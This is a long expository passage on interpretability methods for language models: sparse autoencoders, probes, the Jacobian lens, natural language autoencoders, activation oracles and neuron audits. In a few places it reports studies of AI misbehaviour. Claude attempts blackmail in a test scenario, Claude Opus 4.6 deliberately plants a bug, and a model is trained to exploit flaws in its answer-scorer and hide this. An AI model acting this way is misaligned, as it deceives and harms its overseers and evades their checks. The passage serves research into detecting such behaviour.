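A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly, and the error shrinks only slowly as the dictionary grows. In GPT-2 small, Leask's group found an average squared error of 2.72 with 768 latents and 1.14 with 98,304, so a dictionary 128 times as large removed 58% of the error. They also tested how well the model predicted words from the reconstructions. Its score rose from 87.6% with the smaller dictionary to 97.0% with the larger one, where 0% is its performance with every activation replaced by the average and 100% is its performance with the activations intact.

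An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well on average and still lose a particular concept. Smith's group trained one probe to detect harmful requests from the original activations and another to detect them from an autoencoder's reconstructions. The second probe did significantly worse on new kinds of prompts, so the reconstructions had lost information about harmfulness. The blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction error may poorly predict how useful an autoencoder is for other tasks.

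When researchers steer a model by changing a latent, they often add back the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. This avoids disturbing the model by accident, but the model then keeps using information that no latent represents.

### Random baselines

In real models, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with an autoencoder's latents. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from a known list of features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. Some features occurred in one activation out of 16 and others in one out of about 300,000, to imitate the uneven frequencies in language. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

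The four autoencoders were TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, a version of TopK that sets its limit over a batch of activations instead of each one. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered only 7% to 9%. They all found mainly the most frequent features, since those contribute most to the reconstruction error.

The researchers repeated the test with features that were all equally common. This time TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine threshold of 0.8. Even so, the three weaker designs explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers suggest that TopK's fixed limit for each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

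It is hard to know how far these numbers apply to language models. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45, compared with 0.11 in the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, so the artificial task may be harder in this respect. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the task was solvable, so the test does establish that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance without finding the features. The features also occurred independently of one another, and the researchers expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder.

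Their second experiment used real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to compare normal autoencoders with three versions whose training was restricted. The first had fixed, random decoder directions. The second had a fixed, random encoder, so training could adjust when its latents crossed the threshold and what they added to the reconstruction, but nothing else. In the third, called "soft-frozen", decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma.

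| Version | Variance explained | Concept classification with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The classification test picks the best latent for a concept, such as sentiment or a person's profession, and measures how accurately it separates examples, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test tries to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The interpretability test has a language model use each latent's label to judge which passages activate it. On this test, the best handicapped autoencoder scored 0.87 and the trained one scored 0.90. One latent from a handicapped autoencoder was labeled "words expressing kindness and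 positive traits of individuals", which could easily be mistaken for a discovery about love or positivity.

With more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any given concept by chance, which probably explains part of the classification result. The study's main conclusion, that good scores on these tests don't prove an autoencoder has found the model's features, seems right.

But the results don't show that training achieves little. The soft-frozen version, which does best overall, is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part of length 0.6, which is large in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 limits the learned part to about 0.31, and this lowered the classification score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The close match between trained and handicapped autoencoders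 also depends on choosing the best handicapped version for each measure. In tests over three seeds, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing.

Latents may represent concepts in groups, so Korznikov and colleagues also let a probe use the best five latents. The trained autoencoders beat the best handicapped ones by only 3% to 8%. The researchers add that a group of latents is of limited help to anyone who wants to label and steer individual latents. They present their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders in general.

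The seed experiments give a partial answer. Suppose two soft-frozen directions from different runs both move as far as they can towards the same feature. Because their starting points are nearly perpendicular to the feature and to each other, each direction ends up with a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature and about 0.36 with the other direction. That is well below the 0.7 that counts as a match, yet about half of the latents in trained TopK autoencoders recur in nearly every run. Those latents must have moved much further from their starting points than soft-frozen directions can. This comparison combines results from different models, so running the seed test directly on the handicapped autoencoders would be better.

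Gerasimov's group trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The latents could still get high interpretability scores, but few recurred with other seeds. Checking whether a latent recurs across seeds is therefore a useful second test when its label seems plausible.

### Against probes and prompts

If latents correspond to a model's own concepts, classifiers built from them should be especially accurate when data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, from recognising happiness in tweets to spotting front-page headlines. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

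Picking the best method after seeing the test results would favour whichever side had more versions to try. The researchers therefore chose a method for each task using separate validation data, and checked whether adding latent-based probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of data, this procedure selected a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Average performance didn't improve with few examples or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons, latent-based probes also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

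Google DeepMind's results were similar. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests and tested them on new data sets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training data, and those that used about 20 fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave research on autoencoders a lower priority.

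Sparse autoencoders have also had trouble with steering. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its answers. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. Simple methods steered better than autoencoders, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

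Part of the problem may have been the choice of latents. *AxBench* relied on existing automatic labels and used the same steering strength for every latent. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead chose latents by how well they matched the tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, checked that they affected the output and tuned the strength for each one. Autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because developers train models to follow instructions. However, their method needs labelled data, so it loses the main advantage of autoencoders.

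### Finding concepts nobody has listed

Nearly all these comparisons start with a concept that researchers have already chosen and labelled, which favours probes. An autoencoder can also find concepts that nobody chose in advance, as it did with the third base64 latent. A latent doesn't need high recall to be useful for this. One that fires on most words starting with S, but not on "short", still suggests that the model represents first letters.

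Smith's group makes a related case for keeping autoencoders as a tool, especially for investigating unexplained behaviour. While preparing their data, they noticed from the latents that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have used this difference as a shortcut, so they removed it. But they think they might have found the difference without an autoencoder, given more time. Kantamneni's group got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for flaws in data sets.

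This defence is reasonable, but it rests mostly on individual successes, and some of the faults also affect discovery. A single run misses concepts that other runs find, and even a handicapped autoencoder can produce a latent with a convincing label. A latent is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test. If one seemed to represent devotion between old friends, researchers could check whether it reappears in runs with other seeds, then collect labelled examples and train a probe, which would probably detect that devotion more reliably than the latent.

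## Translating activations into words

Three newer methods return words, whereas a probe returns a score and a sparse autoencoder returns numbered latents that someone still has to name. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to output. A natural language autoencoder generates a short description of an activation, and an activation oracle answers questions about it.

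### The Jacobian lens

Where the logit lens ignores the layers it skips, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what they would do to the activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic study that introduced the method in July 2026, builds and applies it in three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and pick a token and a layer. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in that activation would change each number in the last layer's activation, at the same token and at every later one. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian matrix.
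2. Average these matrices over many tokens in 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by J and apply the model's usual final steps:

scores = unembedding matrix × normalised (J × activation)

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the activation unchanged. The averaging matters because a concept's effect depends on the task. Suppose we push an activation slightly in the same direction in four contexts and measure how the scores of two words change.

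| What the text calls for | Change for "spider" | Change for "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| The animal's name | 2 | 0 |
| A story about the animal | 2 | 0 |
| The number of its legs | 0 | 2 |
| Its colour | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 |

The third context alone would suggest that the direction means "eight". Averaged over the contexts, the direction favours "spider", with a trace of "eight". The tuned lens also corrects for the skipped layers, but it is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to jump ahead to the answer.

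In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens gave "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Claude wrote only the sentence it was copying.

### What a model can report and what it can't

Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction, and usually only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of activation space that such small combinations can reach. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer, so they tested whether it has more influence than that share suggests.

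Their main intervention swaps two concepts. They measure how far an activation extends along the directions for two words, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After a swap of "spider" and "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

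Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, so Claude seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "eight". The "spider" direction might contain some "eight", as in the table above, but that is probably not the only reason it works.

The researchers also computed concept directions from average activations, without the lens, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder.

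| Task | Share of variance inside the J-space | Success when swapping that part | Success when swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from a category | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a question with an unstated middle step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

The first task counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five words, and the second if the matching answer ranked first. When the researchers held the concept's J-space content fixed, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect also went through the J-space.

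Much of a model's processing does not depend on the representations that appear in the lens. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with "French", it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a character-counting experiment, no numbers appeared in the lens while Claude was wrapping lines of text, and replacing the forties with the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. A model can therefore use information that it can't currently report.

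Positivity may be partly automatic in this sense. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token over a range of layers. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step to near zero but hardly affected sentiment classification. But it left in place the directions for the ten words Claude was most likely to say next, which probably included "positive" or "negative" when it was about to answer. Classifying a review may need little silent reasoning, but the J-space could still represent the answer.

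The test closest to love used nine prompts in which a user mentions a recent death while asking for practical help. In the finished model, "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" ranked near the top of the lens while Claude was still processing the message. In the base model, these words tended not to rank that high until the reply. So a word of sympathy in the lens may reflect Claude's upcoming answer, even when the activation comes from the user's text.

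### A theory of consciousness as a guide

The study based its tests on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run separately and outside awareness. A small selection of their results enters a shared workspace, where all the other processes can use it, and we are conscious of this information. We can report it, hold it in mind, reason with it and apply it to new tasks. The study looked for the same abilities and a similar structure in the J-space.

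It found meaningful content in the lens only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. In that range, MLPs amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, which fits the idea that many parts of the network read a shared format. Capacity was also limited. When Claude read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present in the lens at any one point.

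Removing J-space content from some layers made Claude describe its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. It had the same effect when Claude described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years, so the J-space seems to support writing about experience in general. None of the study's results show that Claude experiences anything, and the study takes no position on whether it does.

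In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory's best-known neural version, call the finding a landmark but point out differences from the brain. The J-space holds about 25 words at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although many of those words may belong to the same idea. It also has no dedicated cells, and a transformer largely lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) addresses the last point with two models that run the same layers repeatedly, and finds the main signs of a workspace in both. A J-space is therefore compatible with loops of this kind, though ordinary transformers evidently have one without them.

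### Noise and loose words

Like the logit lens, the J-lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output also has no grammar, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to infer how they are related.

The researchers interpreted the word "fake" differently in two cases. In the blackmail test, they took "fake" and "fictional" as signs that Claude recognised an artificial scenario. When they removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which Claude called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. "Fake" also appeared in a coding session in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to plant one, and there the researchers took it as a sign of deceptive intent. Both interpretations are reasonable, but they rely on the transcripts as much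 as on the lens.

Some readings make no sense, especially in the early layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduced the R-lens, which reduces this problem by changing how errors spread through the calculation of the Jacobians. In October 2026, Anthropic released a further improvement, the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines these Jacobians into one matrix per layer, using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings, so researchers can use it exactly like the original J-lens. The J++ lens also includes the R-lens correction and filters out words that appear for no good reason. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

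The J-lens may not work equally well on every model. The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers on one measure. That is weak evidence against the method, because the test used at most 150 texts to compute J, compared with 1,000 in the original study.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces sentences instead of word lists. It trains two copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is given only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the reconstructor's error and rewards the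 verbalizer for descriptions that keep that error small.

This is the same reconstruction task that a sparse autoencoder performs, but with text in place of the latents. Researchers report the result as the share of variance explained. A value of 0.7 means the error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so both copies were first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each of many text snippets, Claude listed what a language model would need to think about at that point. This training brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and joint training then raised it to 0.6–0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable English.

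The descriptions became more informative during training. Performance improved on five tests with known answers in three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers note that a model that read the original text would probably do well on all five.

The method was more useful for behaviour that nobody could explain from the text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, as if Claude had decided that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In another test, AI agents investigated a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Agents with a natural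 language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

But the descriptions also contain many false details, and they are much more reliable about the general subject than about particulars. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details.

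### Why a false description can score well

Training rewards descriptions that identify an activation, even if they are false. Suppose a model has only two activations, one for praise and one for complaints. The verbalizer writes "a story about a cat" for praise and "a story about a dog" for complaints. The reconstructor learns which description goes with which activation and rebuilds both perfectly, although neither activation has anything to do with animals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this its central objection.

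*How robust are natural language autoencoders* came close to testing this example by first training an autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately implausible summaries. After joint training, it explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% explained by a normal autoencoder. Only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. The normal one had started at 21%, so joint training made its descriptions less plausible while improving its reconstruction. These rates are much worse than for Opus 4.6, perhaps because the model and data set were small, but they show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. The invented descriptions may have worked well partly because they nearly always quoted the last token correctly, which helps the reconstructor a great deal.

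The verbalizer can also invent content by inference. Suppose an activation records that a user faces eviction but contains nothing about the coming reply. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may draw on its knowledge of conversations and write that the assistant is about to offer comfort. That would be a good guess, and it would seem to explain why the "loving" direction was active before Claude answered such a user, but the comfort would not have come from the activation.

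Researchers disagree about whether longer training leads to more made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the standard method added more and more unsupported details, even as its descriptions became better at predicting what the model would do.

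Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem of invented details to guessing a single activation from each description. Suppose one description fits activations at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single guess for both is (0, 0), with the same squared error of 1, so training rewards both descriptions equally. Lek and colleagues instead reward descriptions that distinguish between whole ranges of possible activations. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this slowed the growth of invented details and kept the gains in usefulness.

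Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims through other changes and let the verbalizer use several layers and tokens at once. They tested it on tasks such as noticing that a model has silently made something up. Every score improved early in training, but some later fell, so the autoencoder with the best reconstruction may not be the best at finding problems.

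### Activation oracles

An activation oracle takes a model's activations and a question about them, such as whether the model thinks someone is testing it. Karvonen and colleagues, who named the method in 2025, trained a copy of a model on questions whose answers they knew from the text that produced the activations. Researchers can easily ask an oracle about a particular concept, but the question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the model believes the user is Russian may say yes just because that is plausible, whereas a natural language autoencoder has to mention Russian without being prompted.

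Fraser-Taliente's group also trained oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. When asked why Claude had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently gave an unrelated reason about making a brand name memorable.

Oracles can also fail to mention something that is in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026) reports a test with copies of Qwen3-8B trained to keep a word secret, such as "moon" or "leaf". Some copies gave hints about their word, and others refused to discuss it. One might expect an oracle trained on a copy with a particular secret to become especially good at finding that secret. The table shows the results for copies trained only on the hint-giving game.

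| What the oracle was trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

A probe could still recover the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, and further tests showed that the failure occurred in the later steps that turn the information into an answer. These oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was present so constantly during training that it never helped them choose between answers. All the oracles did worse on copies that refused to discuss their secret, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

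This is a serious problem for anyone who trains an oracle on the model they want to investigate. For example, if that model were always affectionate, the oracle might fail to report affection.

### Checking the words

The simplest check is to compare a description with the text the model was reading. This exposes invented quotations and names, but it can't settle claims about what the model was planning or believed. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging each claim separately, by whether it is true of the activation and based on it. Even a claim that passes may not show how later layers use the information.

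Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several checks that don't need the original text:

- They looked for claims that recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens, and these were more often true. A verbalizer with a fixed bias would repeat its mistakes too, however.
- They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more harm on average, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. False claims related to the text also helped the reconstructor more than unrelated ones, probably because the wrong Korean chronicle still points to Korean history.
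- They paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, which made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a secret code in the wording. It would not catch the cat and the dog, because "a tale about a feline" still identifies the activation for praise.

Causal tests give stronger evidence. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then steered Claude with the difference. In about half of the attempts, Claude replaced the original rhyme, usually with "mouse" or "house". This could mean only that text containing "mouse" makes Claude say "mouse". In a second test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of which numbers would earn a reward, and Claude switched from even to odd numbers more often.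 The edit named neither kind of number as the new answer, so its effect is harder to explain by word choice. But Claude's behaviour on this prompt was fragile and did not replicate on the public version.

The researchers also checked whether the descriptions changed with the situation. When they rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests, mentions of being tested became less common in the descriptions or stayed the same. In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, Claude never said it suspected one. This supports using the descriptions to compare situations, but not to estimate how strong Claude's suspicion was. In the blackmail test, Claude's suspicion showed up less often in the descriptions than in its written reasoning, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from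 each transcript.

Descriptions in words are usually easy to understand but may be false, whereas a probe or sparse autoencoder latent gives an exact measurement of something that may be hard to identify. The J-lens falls between the two. Its words come from a fixed calculation, so they aren't made up, but whoever interprets them may still invent a story to connect them.

Missed concepts are also harder to count in text descriptions. A probe scores every token, so researchers can calculate its recall from labelled passages. A description has room for only a few points. If it leaves out love, the activation may not have contained the concept, other information may have mattered more for rebuilding the activation, or the verbalizer may never have learned to mention love.

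## Whether single neurons carry readable concepts

Researchers have to train probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalizers, and the training can introduce errors unrelated to the model they are studying. Neurons avoid this problem because the model itself computes and uses their outputs. A single unit occasionally matches a concept people recognise, as with the sentiment unit that Radford's group found in 2017. By 2023, however, many researchers saw such units as exceptions and had turned to sparse autoencoders. In three studies from October and November 2026, researchers argue that this move away from neurons was premature.

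### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Much of the early evidence that single neurons don't carry readable concepts came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Its first layers were fairly easy to understand, but the deeper ones looked chaotic. Researchers estimated that people could make sense of only about 5% of the neurons in the last layer, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. The most famous problem case was neuron 55 in layer 4e, which responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The original description, quoted in the blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, also listed cat legs.

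*Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes a second case, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition. They thought the network had stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

Single neurons in language models also looked hard to interpret. In a 2023 OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote explanations of neurons in GPT-2 based on examples of what activated them. The researchers then tested how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activations. By their most generous measure, they could explain only about 1.7% of neurons. In the same year, the median neuron in Bricken's one-layer model scored 0 for interpretability.

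A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple function or that the explanation was bad. Better tools soon gave some support to the second possibility. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write such explanations and published one for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The explanations scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. But experts may also write poor explanations for neurons that have no simple function, so this result doesn't show how many such neurons there are.

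### The cat and the car, looked at again

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that both InceptionV1 cases were mistakes caused partly by the tools. To see what a neuron responded to, researchers used to generate an image that activated it as strongly as possible. Cammarata reports that these images tended to acquire whiskers and fur even when the neuron was responding to something else, because the training images included so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what lowered each neuron's activation.

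On this interpretation, neuron 55 responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate it, and round shapes suppress it. Cat legs fit less obviously, though a pair of them can form an upside-down V. If the interpretation is right, a plain drawing of a V should activate the neuron and a cat curled up in a ball should not.

The dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, which is true of many photographs of dogs and of cars. On this reading, the network never stored the car concept in the dog neurons. Cammarata adds that superposition would require a later neuron to recover "car" from the combination, and none does. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind, and nobody seems to have published one.

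Two corrected examples can't show how common mixed neurons are, so the retrained networks are better evidence. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) describes a comparison between InceptionV1 and ConvNeXt, a more modern design with a similar number of parameters, trained on the same data. About 99% of the neurons in ConvNeXt's last layer had a fairly clear function, so a shortage of neurons is unlikely to be the main reason for InceptionV1's mixed neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the old architecture, which later designs fixed for other reasons.

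Cammarata also cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Each of the ten neurons then responded to a wider range of related shapes. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things.

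This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because curves appear in nearly every photograph and the hypothesis doesn't predict much packing for features that common. In the toy networks of Elhage's group, superposition appeared only when features were absent from most inputs. Another of Cammarata's experiments is a better test. In image models that differed in size by a factor of up to 300, the smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. Any one kind of car is rare, so a network that packed rare features together arbitrarily could have paired it with a kind of bird, but the smaller models grouped it with other cars.

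### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata accepts that many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated, and explains most of these cases by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron repeatedly comes to detect things similar to those it already detects. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but has nothing in common with "iy".

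A researcher who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, but following it through training would show one original function that was later extended to other inputs. Training plausibly works this way because it changes the weights in small steps, so it can more easily extend a neuron to an input that already activates it a little than to one that doesn't activate it at all.

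A patient observer can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. 高 imagines a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and, through yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields, ends up responding to broccoli. Such a story is convincing only if something else supports it. Researchers can check whether the links appeared in the right order during training, or whether the explanation predicts how the neuron will respond to new text.

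Even if recursive generalization explains how the neuron came to combine these things, and so makes the combination less arbitrary, the neuron is still a poor detector for any one of them. A researcher who used it to find texts about home repairs would also get texts about Riyadh.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Most current language models use a slightly more complicated neuron than the simple design described at the start. It takes two dot products of its input, with two different learned vectors, called the gate and the up vector:

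activation = SiLU(gate vector · input) × (up vector · input)

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first number therefore determines whether the neuron is on, and the second determines the sign of its output.

| Gate | Up | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |

Each neuron multiplies one fixed output vector by this activation, so strong negative and strong positive activations add vectors that point in opposite directions. The two signs can therefore serve different functions, and Cammarata counts them as two separate poles.

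In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The 90% can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023 because, as DeepTech深科技 points out, the two projects used different models, tools and standards. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose explanation passed a prediction test, and the 90% is the share of poles judged to have one main function.

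A test on 200 randomly chosen neurons comes closer to measuring how well explanations predict activation. An AI agent used each neuron's explanation to write new texts that should activate the neuron and others that were close in meaning but should not. Among the explanations that could be tested for the positive pole, 76% of the texts that should activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of those that should not. With equal numbers of both, about 87% of the strongly activating texts would have been ones expected to activate the neuron. The similarity in meaning makes this a demanding test, and the explanations clearly contain information about what activates the neurons.

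However, the test can't reveal what an explanation leaves out. Suppose a neuron responds to Colorado and to violins, and its explanation mentions only Colorado. The agent would write about Colorado and perhaps Utah but never about violins, so the explanation would get a perfect score.

### Silencing the weak activations

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

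For example, a loss of 2 would rise to 2.058, and the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct token would fall to about 94% of its earlier value. That is a small drop in performance after removing so many activations. Bricken's group had only a plausible guess that strong activations matter most in larger models. Tigges's group found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so explanations that cover only these extremes may be good enough for many purposes.

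A model could still pass this test easily after losing a rare skill, because the test averages the loss over all tokens. If the whole increase fell on 1% of tokens that had started with an average loss, the loss on those tokens would rise by 290%.

The researchers also sorted each neuron's firings by which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output. They called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Whether the two count as related is debatable, since "Colorado" and "tornado" end alike and Colorado has tornadoes, but the method at least reveals the second mode.

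They then tested how much a written description reveals about a neuron:

- Given only the description, a model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the predicted values in its place and recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
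- AI agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is weaker evidence than it seems because random text is an easy comparison. A passage about Colorado is easy to tell from a recipe but harder to tell from a passage about Utah. The 73% is stronger evidence because it depends on the activations the model uses. A description that left out half of a neuron's important firings should score badly on that measure. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

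### What a neuron adds to the model

All these tests concern what activates a neuron. In an Anthropic Fellows study later in November, Shone and Dunlap looked mainly at what neurons add to the residual stream. They read the output vectors with the J-lens, which lists the words a vector makes more likely.

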